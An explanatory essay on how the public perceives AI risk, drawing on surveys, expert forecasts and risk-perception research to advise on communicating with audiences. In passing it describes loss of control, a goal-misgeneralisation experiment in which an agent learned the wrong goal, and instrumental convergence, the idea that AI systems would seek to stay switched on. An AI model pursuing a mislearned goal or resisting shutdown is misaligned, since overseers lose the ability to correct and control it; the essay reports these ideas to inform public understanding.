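# Explaining AI risk to the public: misperception, first-hand experience and framing

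## Background: what it means to misperceive AI risk

AI risk is possible harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers scam calls in cloned voices, jobs lost to software and human extinction. Most people have some opinion about it, whether or not they have used an AI system. Officials, researchers and campaigners try to explain AI risk to the public, often because they think the public has got it wrong. That is hard to establish, because nobody yet knows the right answer for much of AI risk.

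A misperception is a belief that conflicts with established fact, or a level of worry that does not follow from what the person believes. Merely disagreeing with an expert is not a misperception. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity within ten years but is not worried has a misperception of the second kind, as does someone who lies awake worrying about a machine uprising they consider impossible.

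### Kinds of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is the easiest to picture, since it only requires someone with bad intentions to use a better tool. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people, and government-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

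AI malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it. Mild cases include a chatbot making up information or giving bad advice. The most severe is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. This could happen if a system learns the wrong goal, as one did in a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the spot equally, so the agent's behavior didn't show which goal it had learned until the coin was moved. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but their evidence stops in December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

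Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even when each system works as intended. They include effects on employment and wages, on how much people think for themselves, and on relationships. For example, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact.

Extinction is an outcome that either misuse or loss of control could in principle produce, not a separate category of risk. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's power over its future. People often contrast it with immediate harms, which AI already causes or will probably cause soon, such as job loss, misinformation, bias and harm to children. The evidence for harms from AI-generated media is solid, while the evidence for risks that depend on future systems consists of modeling, laboratory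 studies and theory.

People who answer a survey question about "the risks of AI" may have different things in mind. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked US adults which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) points out that researchers usually collect one general rating, such as from "not risky" to "risky", and do not measure what people base it on. Two people who both answer "very concerned" could be a father thinking of his daughter's homework and someone who has read warnings about extinction, and an explanation that helps one of them will not address the other's concern.

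### Why AI is hard to judge from outside

AI changes within months. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. On April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. That day the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) and members of the public, opened a survey asking how high the record would be by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

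Experts have misjudged the speed of AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI an 8.6% chance of achieving the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it reached in July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts on that panel raised their average estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it silly and never went back may be judging AI by a product that no longer exists, even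 if they remember it accurately.

The same product can, oddly, be both a homework helper and the subject of extinction warnings, because its useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A system that writes working code can also help write malware. A few conversations with an AI can also leave someone far too impressed or not impressed enough. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. People who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones, but an AI's performance on one kind of task is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

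The worst outcomes of AI have no track record. Insurers can price car accidents because they have data on so many, but nobody will have comparable data on the loss of human control in time for it to be useful. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in a bad policy, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Members of the public deciding how much to worry face much the same dilemma and have less time to study the evidence.

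### Errors, forecasts and values

Some beliefs about AI are false. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a survey question about what a chatbot does when it answers a prompt. Only 28% of respondents knew that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a prewritten script, and 6% that a human in the background types the reply. The database answer is somewhat understandable, since many chatbots now search the web before answering, but even then they produce their sentences by prediction. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a broader survey from July 2026, which asked 5,154 US adults from an online panel to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. The average score was 48%, roughly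 what random guessing would produce if there were no "don't know" option.

Beliefs about what AI can do are factual too, though they become outdated. "AI cannot reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad" was true in 2024 and is false now. Other statements are true or false depending on how they are read. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". This is a fair description of most everyday use if it means that a chatbot waits for a prompt. The experiment with the coin showed that it is false if it means that AI systems never act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. A pollster has to know which meaning the respondent took before marking the answer wrong.

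Forecasts are harder to judge than factual beliefs, because the outcomes are not yet known. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts think that dangers such as mass unemployment or loss of control are decades away, while others think that severe threats to public safety could come within a few years. A lay person who agrees with either group has not made an error. An explainer can still fairly point out bad reasoning, such as ignoring known evidence or holding two probabilities that contradict each other, but has weaker grounds for criticizing a forecast because it is far from the median expert's.

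People can also agree about the facts and the forecast but want different things. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults whether AI systems will ever have feelings or a point of view, and found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts of when this will happen. Yet 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers, and 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of the researchers. More data about the technology would not close these gaps. The public did give more weight to the chance that AI systems will never have such experiences, but that would, if anything, be a reason to want less regulation.

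Copyright divides people in a similar way. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 31% of AI practitioners but only 4% of the public favored training models on copyrighted work without consent. Their sample was small (76 practitioners and 212 others, mostly in Europe, recruited through mailing lists and social media), but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise. They also note a possible conflict of interest, since quick access to data may benefit practitioners' pay and careers. Trust matters too. In a Pew report covered by The Next Web in *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same of companies developing it responsibly. Someone who distrusts the people in charge can rationally rate a risk higher than an engineer who knows the same technical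 facts but trusts those people more.

Opinions about AI risk usually mix factual beliefs, forecasts and judgments about whom to trust. A nurse who calls her hospital's new AI system dangerous may think that it copies answers out of a database, expect colleagues to lose their jobs because of it, and distrust the managers who bought it. A short explanation can correct her about the database. Evidence from other hospitals might change her forecast a little, but her view of the managers depends on what they have done.

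### Which experts?

The public's view of AI is usually judged against expert opinion, and the gap between the two is large. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports the same 17% for a similar question in early 2026. In the Pew survey, 76% of the experts expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 24% of the public.

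The expert results depend on which experts were surveyed. McClain and colleagues invited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and left the answers unweighted because no reliable census of AI experts exists. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Experts at universities were much more likely than those in private companies to lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (60% against 39%). Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone an expert on labor markets or elections, which are a good part of what the question covers. Experts and the public had similar levels of concern about several specific risks. Inaccurate information from AI highly concerned 70% of the experts and 66% of the public, and biased decisions highly concerned 55% of each. The public was much more concerned about job loss (56%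 against 25%) and about people losing connection with one another (57% against 37%).

Experts disagree about existential risk, so there is no single expert view against which to judge the public's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. Group estimates are low but also differ. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for a 2024 paper and found a median estimate of about 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction, as summarized in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by AI this century at roughly 3%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic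 Risks* presents the case against relying on such numbers, because busy senior people may ignore the invitation while keen ones answer, and guesses about the distant future may be worth little whoever makes them.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that their views fell into two clusters. One treated AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with basic concepts of AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried. Field takes this as a sign that not knowing the concepts makes people less concerned, but it may equally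 be that people who are already worried go and read about them. The correlation cannot separate the two explanations. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

Even when experts sound alarmed, their estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 risks. The panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. On the survey's scale, a financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and so do a million deaths. Telling people that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" creates a misperception if they take "catastrophe" to mean extinction.

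### Too frightened, too complacent, or reasonable

Those who think the public is too frightened can point to the Pew figures, where people who know the technology are far more hopeful about it, and to the harm done when fear keeps people from useful tools. They can add that the loudest warnings are not typical. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and describe a public debate in which a few powerful voices push extreme promises and threats. Karanam, one of the team, writes that the researchers' own worries made "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. But much of the public does not seem to believe those headlines either. In the US study *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, most participants rejected the idea that AI will take over the world, so fear of a takeover is probably not the main reason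 Americans are gloomy about AI.

The argument that the public is complacent about AI rests on how quickly and how much people expect it to change society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The public also expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040. Experts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, so a public that expects even slower progress is likely to be unprepared. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. This argument is compatible with the Pew gap, because a person can expect AI to be bad for the country and still underestimate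 how much it will change the country.

On the remaining view, the public is reasonable and weighs different considerations than experts do. Researchers on a British survey told Communications of the ACM that people hold nuanced views about what AI might mean for society without needing the technical detail. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and put most of the responsibility for reducing those risks on developers and governments. People who would bear a harm and cannot prevent it have good reason to want a wider margin of safety than the people who build the product, even if both groups agree on the odds. This explains the disagreement over regulation and consent better than ignorance does, but it does not justify believing that a human types the replies, and it does little to support the forecast of 2037.

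### The deficit model

Much public communication about science assumes that people disagree with experts because they lack information, and would agree if they had more of it. Critics named this the deficit model. In Britain they associate it with the Royal Society's 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science*, which urged scientists to explain their work to the public. The model predicts that people who know more should agree with experts more, and researchers can test this.

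*Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Nick Allum and colleagues, 2008) pooled surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science tended to view it slightly more favorably. But on contested subjects, more knowledge can go with wider disagreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with the highest scores in science literacy and numeracy were the most divided along cultural lines about the risk of climate change.

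The main objection, beyond the weak correlations, is that people judge a message partly by who sends it, by what they already know from their own lives and by what they stand to lose, and that the experts may be the ones who are missing something. The standard example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in the north of England, *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive cesium on the hills, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Scientists assured the farmers that the contamination would pass within weeks. They had relied on how cesium behaves in clay, but in the acid, peaty soil of those hills, grass could still take it up, and the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers also knew things about grazing on the fells that the scientists had not asked about. A lack of knowledge about physics does not explain why they stopped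 believing official advice.

Information is still useful. The 45% who picture a chatbot as a database have a knowledge deficit with practical consequences, because a person who thinks she is reading a stored and checked record has no reason to double-check a dose of medicine.

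## Finding out what an audience already believes

Anyone who has to explain AI risk should first ask the audience what they think AI is, which harms they expect, how likely they think those harms are, how much they care about AI compared with other problems, and whom they trust on the subject. Each question has to be asked separately, because someone may be frightened of AI but still think a disaster is unlikely and care more about grocery prices when voting.

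National polls give a rough idea of how an average audience would answer. They also show how much answers depend on the way a question is asked, which matters as much for a show of hands in a library as for a survey of thousands.

### How the question shapes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys of overall views of AI from 2026. In all five, more people were negative than positive, but the size of the gap varied widely. In a Pew survey in June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of less than two to one.

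The most obvious difference is that Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose a side or give no opinion. The negative share is about the same in both polls, so the people in Pew's middle may be mostly mild optimists who choose the positive side when pushed. The wording could also explain the different results, since "excited" describes a feeling and "more good than harm" is a judgment about results. A diabetic who expects AI to bring her a better drug but isn't excited about it would count as positive in Quinnipiac's poll but not in Pew's. Because the polls differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which matters more. Either way, it would be misleading to report that only 9% of Americans see any good in AI.

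Many people are both optimistic and concerned about AI, and not only in the United States. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey about the technology behind chatbots, found both attitudes among the British public, with men consistently more positive than women. People's views also vary widely by subject, which a question about AI in general doesn't show. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about seven areas separately, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, 19% on the economy and 5% on relations between the United States and China.

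Some poll results change little when the question format changes. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), conducted in February 2026, 63% of US adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% chose "not sure", which Pew had offered as an answer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% for a similar question that the pollster AP-NORC asked in September, when nearly everyone picked one of the three speeds. The share answering "about the right pace" was 19% in the Pew poll and about a quarter in the AP-NORC poll. Most people who choose "not sure" seem to be people who would not otherwise say that AI is advancing too quickly.

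Party differences are less stable across questions. In Pew's June survey, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited. When AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too quickly, the gap was 22 points (76% against 54%). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. A speaker who hears that AI does or doesn't divide the parties should find out which survey question the claim is based on.

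Even "using AI" means different things to different people. In the February survey by Pew Research Center, 51% of adults said they interact with AI at least once a day. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April how often they use AI tools, only 18% said daily. Someone who reads the AI summary above her search results may have interacted with AI without thinking that she used it. The YouGov article also has a misleading heading, which puts the share of Americans who use AI every day at more than four in five. The correct figure for daily use is 18%, and 81% is the share who have ever used AI.

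Survey results also depend on who answers. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, which are drawn at random from the whole population. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four used panels of people recruited at random, mostly by mail. Many other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% of that age group did so when Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel. A few people who click without reading can make a rare belief look common, so small percentages from opt-in panels are especially doubtful. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it makes the estimate more precise without making the sample more representative.

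### What people take AI to be

Gottfried and colleagues asked people to say in their own words which technology AI brings to mind. Chatbots topped the list. Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Only 1% mentioned scams, and 1% work or jobs. Some people named science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A speaker who warns about agents escaping human control is therefore raising something that hardly anyone in the audience already had in mind, and some listeners will picture a robot from a film instead.

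In the same survey, 96% of respondents had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard or read a lot, up from 26% in 2022. But only 18% of adults felt extremely or very confident using a chatbot, and having heard about AI does not mean they know how a chatbot works.

The most detailed recent evidence on that comes from the survey that revealed the database belief. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults in August 2025, and Mishra analyzed the answers. While 86% knew that chatbots are for writing and answering questions in text, only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text. A third thought that programmers had written rules for them, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. These mistakes affect how people think about risk. Someone who believes that programmers wrote the rules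 will naturally assume that programmers can remove a dangerous behavior by rewriting a rule, and may find talk of losing control absurd.

Some quiz questions test vocabulary more than understanding. Only 51% of people picked the right meaning of "hallucination", and Mishra concludes from this that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought that the AI creates images in its mind. But in the February survey by Pew Research Center, three-quarters of people who do not use chatbots said that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major or minor reason. Many people evidently suspect that chatbots get things wrong but don't know the industry's word for it. Questions about other jargon have the same problem. Only 34% of Americans could tell YouGov that LLM stands for "large language model", and only 41% of people who use AI daily could.

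The textbook answer, that a chatbot predicts the next word, is incomplete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls people's informal explanations of these systems folk theories and points out that most of them contain some truth. The next-word explanation leaves out that developers usually train the model further on human examples and preferences, then build it into a product that may search documents, store information and operate other software. Such a product can carry out the model's text as a command and feed the result back to the model, which then predicts the next command. An explainer who corrects the database belief by saying that AI is "just autocomplete" replaces it with another misperception, and the audience may then dismiss what such a system can do.

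Memory causes similar confusion. Some people think a chatbot remembers everything they tell it, and others think it remembers nothing. Lin explains that the model itself does not change during a conversation, but the conversation serves as a temporary working memory and the product may keep separate records. What is remembered therefore depends on the product. A wrong belief about storage could lead one user to worry far too much about privacy and another user of the same chatbot to worry far too little.

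A multiple-choice question can only find the mistakes that its writer thought of. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) contains a ready-made question on how language models generate text. Its wrong answers are copying text, using search engines and following a complex set of strict rules. Someone who thinks a human types the replies would find no matching answer, and someone who thinks the replies come from a database would have to choose the search engine as the closest match. It is better to ask people to describe in their own words what happens after they press "enter", and to offer choices afterwards if a count is needed. The introduction to the question also needs care, because the study found that presenting language models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them.

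### Which harms people expect

Americans are more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question made people pick one, so the 33% leaves out anyone who fears both but is more concerned about humans. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

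*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 people in the United States rated 16 possible concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The researchers recruited them online in October 2025, and the sample was small and not random. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, ranked 13th, and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked last.

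Most of this ranking is uncertain. The averages are so close that many of their confidence intervals overlap, and a different sample of 403 people might well have ranked superintelligence eighth. The results do support a difference between the top three concerns and the bottom twelve, and AI suffering is clearly below everything else. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". It is accurate to say that the public ranks superintelligence 13th out of 16, but listeners will probably think this means nobody is concerned about it.

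The descriptions that participants read may have influenced their ratings. The scam description mentioned criminals who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent, while the study's short definition of superintelligence includes the phrase "hypothetical scenario". The list also left out some worries that became more common during the study, such as the effects of data centers on nearby communities and children's access to inappropriate content. A community group worried about a data center planned next door could fill in all 16 ratings without mentioning that concern. This is the main reason to ask an open question before showing anyone a list.

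It also helps to ask whom people expect AI to harm, because many worried people think the harm will mostly happen to others. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. Pew Research Center found a smaller gap, with 40% of adults expecting AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting a negative impact on themselves.

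### Worry, likelihood and salience

Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among important problems. It is easy to confuse with worry, and both are easy to confuse with a forecast of what will happen. Two American polls from 2026 show how much the three can differ.

| Poll | What people answered | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Worry |
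| The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), May and June, registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Perceived likelihood |
| The same poll | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | Salience |

The magazine The Argument ran the second poll, which surveyed 3,008 voters. One sensible person could give all of these seemingly contradictory answers without making an error that an explanation could correct. Suppose a woman accepts the median answer in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A 5% chance of that is a good reason to be very concerned, so she belongs to the 73%. She does not think extinction is likely, so she is not part of the 27%. If she is also behind on her rent and caring for a sick parent, AI will not be among her top two issues.

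The three figures measure different things, so none can replace another. The 73% includes both people who think the chance is tiny and people who think it is nearly certain. Roser restates it as the share of Americans who "believe there is a risk" to the survival of humanity. That is fair if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that three-quarters of the country expects to die. The 27% measures what people think will happen, but not whether it troubles them or whether they want anyone to act. The 6% is a poor measure of worry because the question covers only people's top two issues, so someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, counts the same as someone who never thinks about it.

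For that reason "don't care", in the title of The Argument's poll, overstates the data. The poll found that 27% of voters think extinction likely, and 25% think it likely but do not rank AI among their top issues. Only about 2% therefore think extinction likely and do rank AI that high. Most of the 6% who put AI near the top must have other reasons, perhaps their jobs or their children's schooling. Someone who wants to reach the people who already care most about AI should not assume that they are thinking about extinction. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

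Ratings of importance also depend on whether people have to choose between priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. Labow reports the same share for protecting US workers. Respondents could rate as many goals important as they liked, and they compared them only with other goals for AI. The result shows what people want from an AI policy, but not whether they would change their vote to get it.

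### Why people reject a warning

Polls don't usually record why people disagree with a statement. The best-known attempt to find out concerns the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 new participants whether they agreed and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

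The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. Some did not believe that AI would cause extinction (23.4%), and others thought it was not a threat yet (21.6%). One person in the latter group could not get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was a long way off. Smaller groups wrote that humans would keep AI under control (8.8%), that it brings benefits (8.8%), or that it could not do such harm, for example because it has no feelings (5%). Only 2.9% mentioned science fiction.

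The statement's wording probably produced some of these reasons. It put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. One person's full answer was "It's not nuclear war bad". As Rethink Priorities also points out, someone who wrote this might still support strict regulation. Some of the other comments contain factual mistakes, such as the belief that AI can only do what people program it to do. But the two groups where such mistakes were most common, "control" and "not capable", together made up less than 14% of the comments. Putting climate change first is a matter of priorities, and "not yet" is a forecast that some experts shared. Debunking myths would therefore not have addressed most of these people's reasons.

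The study's counts are not a good guide to current public opinion. The participants came from an online recruitment site, half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and they were describing the AI of 2023. People are also not very good at knowing why they believe things, so the reason they write down may be one they found afterwards, and answering it will not necessarily change their minds. The method is still worth copying, because "why do you say that?" is easy to ask and often shows that two people who ticked the same box disagree with each other.

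### Questions to put to an audience

The questions below suit a public meeting, a class or a short form. A group of 30 volunteers cannot represent the country, but it does not need to if the aim is only to talk to them. The question about important problems has to come before anyone mentions AI, because people who have come to a talk about AI, or have just answered five questions on it, will rank it higher. Written answers work better than discussion at this stage, because the first confident speaker tends to set the subject for everyone else.

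It is best to let people name the sources they trust. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted. If the question offers only a list of institutions, a distrustful audience will reject them all, and the explainer will not learn who they would listen to, such as a local pharmacist.

| Question | Error it guards against |
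|---|---|
| Which two or three problems matter most to you at the moment? | Taking worry about AI for a sign that it ranks high |
| What do you picture when you hear "AI"? | Talking about autonomous agents to people who are thinking of a homework chatbot |
| What do you think happens between your question and a chatbot's answer? | Correcting a mistake that the audience does not make, or missing one that it does |
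| What good do you expect from AI, if any? | Treating worried people as opponents of the technology |
| What harm do you expect, and to whom? | Reading one's own list of risks into the answers |
| How likely is that harm, and how soon? | Taking concern for a forecast |
| What makes you think so? | Answering an objection that nobody raised |
| Whose word would you take on this, and whose would you doubt? | Relying on an authority that the audience does not accept |

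## Why people dismiss the risk, become alarmed or lose interest

In a common account of public opinion about AI, people ignore the risk until something frightening happens, then panic, then lose interest. Research on older hazards, mostly nuclear power, pollution and climate change, offers explanations for each of these reactions, though some of the explanations fit AI better than others. Polls from 2021 to 2026 can partly show whether the public really moves from one reaction to the next.

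### Why people dismiss AI risk

Many people agree that AI could be dangerous but feel that the danger has little to do with them. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman describe four ways in which an event can seem distant: it may be in the future, happen far away, happen to other people, or be unlikely. They argue that people think about distant things more abstractly. Extinction caused by AI is distant in most of these ways, while a scam call that uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice is not distant in any of them for the person who receives it.

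ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll that fits this theory. In it, 57% of US adults called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally. Physical distance seemed to matter too, since about two-thirds opposed new data centers in the United States and even more opposed them in their own community.

A person can think about a danger abstractly and still worry about it. In a British survey on climate change, Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2012) found that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned, but people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more willing to act. People who describe AI risk as distant may also sincerely expect it to be far off, as some experts do.

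People also underestimate how quickly a doubling quantity grows. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a rising series of numbers, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to continue it. Often two-thirds of participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

Suppose that an AI system can complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and that this limit doubles every six months. (The rate is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) After a year the limit has doubled twice, to four hours. Someone who expects the same three-hour gain every year will forecast a limit of 16 hours after five years. But by then the limit will have doubled ten times, to 1,024 hours, which is about six months of full-time work.

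| Years from now | Doubling every six months | Adding three hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours |

The two forecasts agree after one year, so someone who checks then has no reason to prefer either. After five years, the steady forecast is too low by a factor of 64.

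In March, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which fits this bias. The public's forecast for AI's progress on software tasks is years behind the experts'. This also fits the bias but does not prove it, because many people have never seen a measurement of AI progress and may be guessing.

The opposite mistake is to assume that growth always continues. Growth slows when a resource such as money, electricity or data runs out, so someone who projects endless doubling can be wrong by just as much. The table also measures the length of tasks rather than danger, so a system that can work for a thousand hours is not necessarily a thousand times more harmful than one that can work for one hour.

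Science fiction may give people another reason to dismiss AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about existential risk from AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that once someone mentions a film, its plot becomes the starting point for the discussion, even if everyone agrees that it is fiction. A listener who hears "loss of control" and pictures *The Terminator* may reasonably reject the robot army, but then believe she has dealt with the whole subject when she has not yet considered a system without a body that learned the wrong goal.

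There is little evidence that films often lead people to dismiss the risk. Hardly anyone mentioned this when explaining to Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the CAIS statement, though the true share could be higher because people may not notice how a film has influenced them. Films could just as well make people more afraid, by giving them a memorable picture of a disaster that has never happened. Other people may avoid the subject because it makes them think about death, and a survey asking for their reasons would probably miss that too.

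### Why people become alarmed

Experts and the public often disagree about which hazards are most dangerous. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well scientists understand the danger. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, but the other groups' ratings did not.

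Slovic found that most of the characteristics clustered into two groups. The first, "dread", describes hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second, "unknown risk", describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unknown risk had less effect on these judgments.

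Loss of control over AI has nearly all of these characteristics, while a homework chatbot has few. This helps explain how someone can use AI every day and still be afraid of it. It also suggests that alarm may not fade as AI becomes familiar. Most Americans under 30 use chatbots, yet their concern has grown faster than any other age group's.

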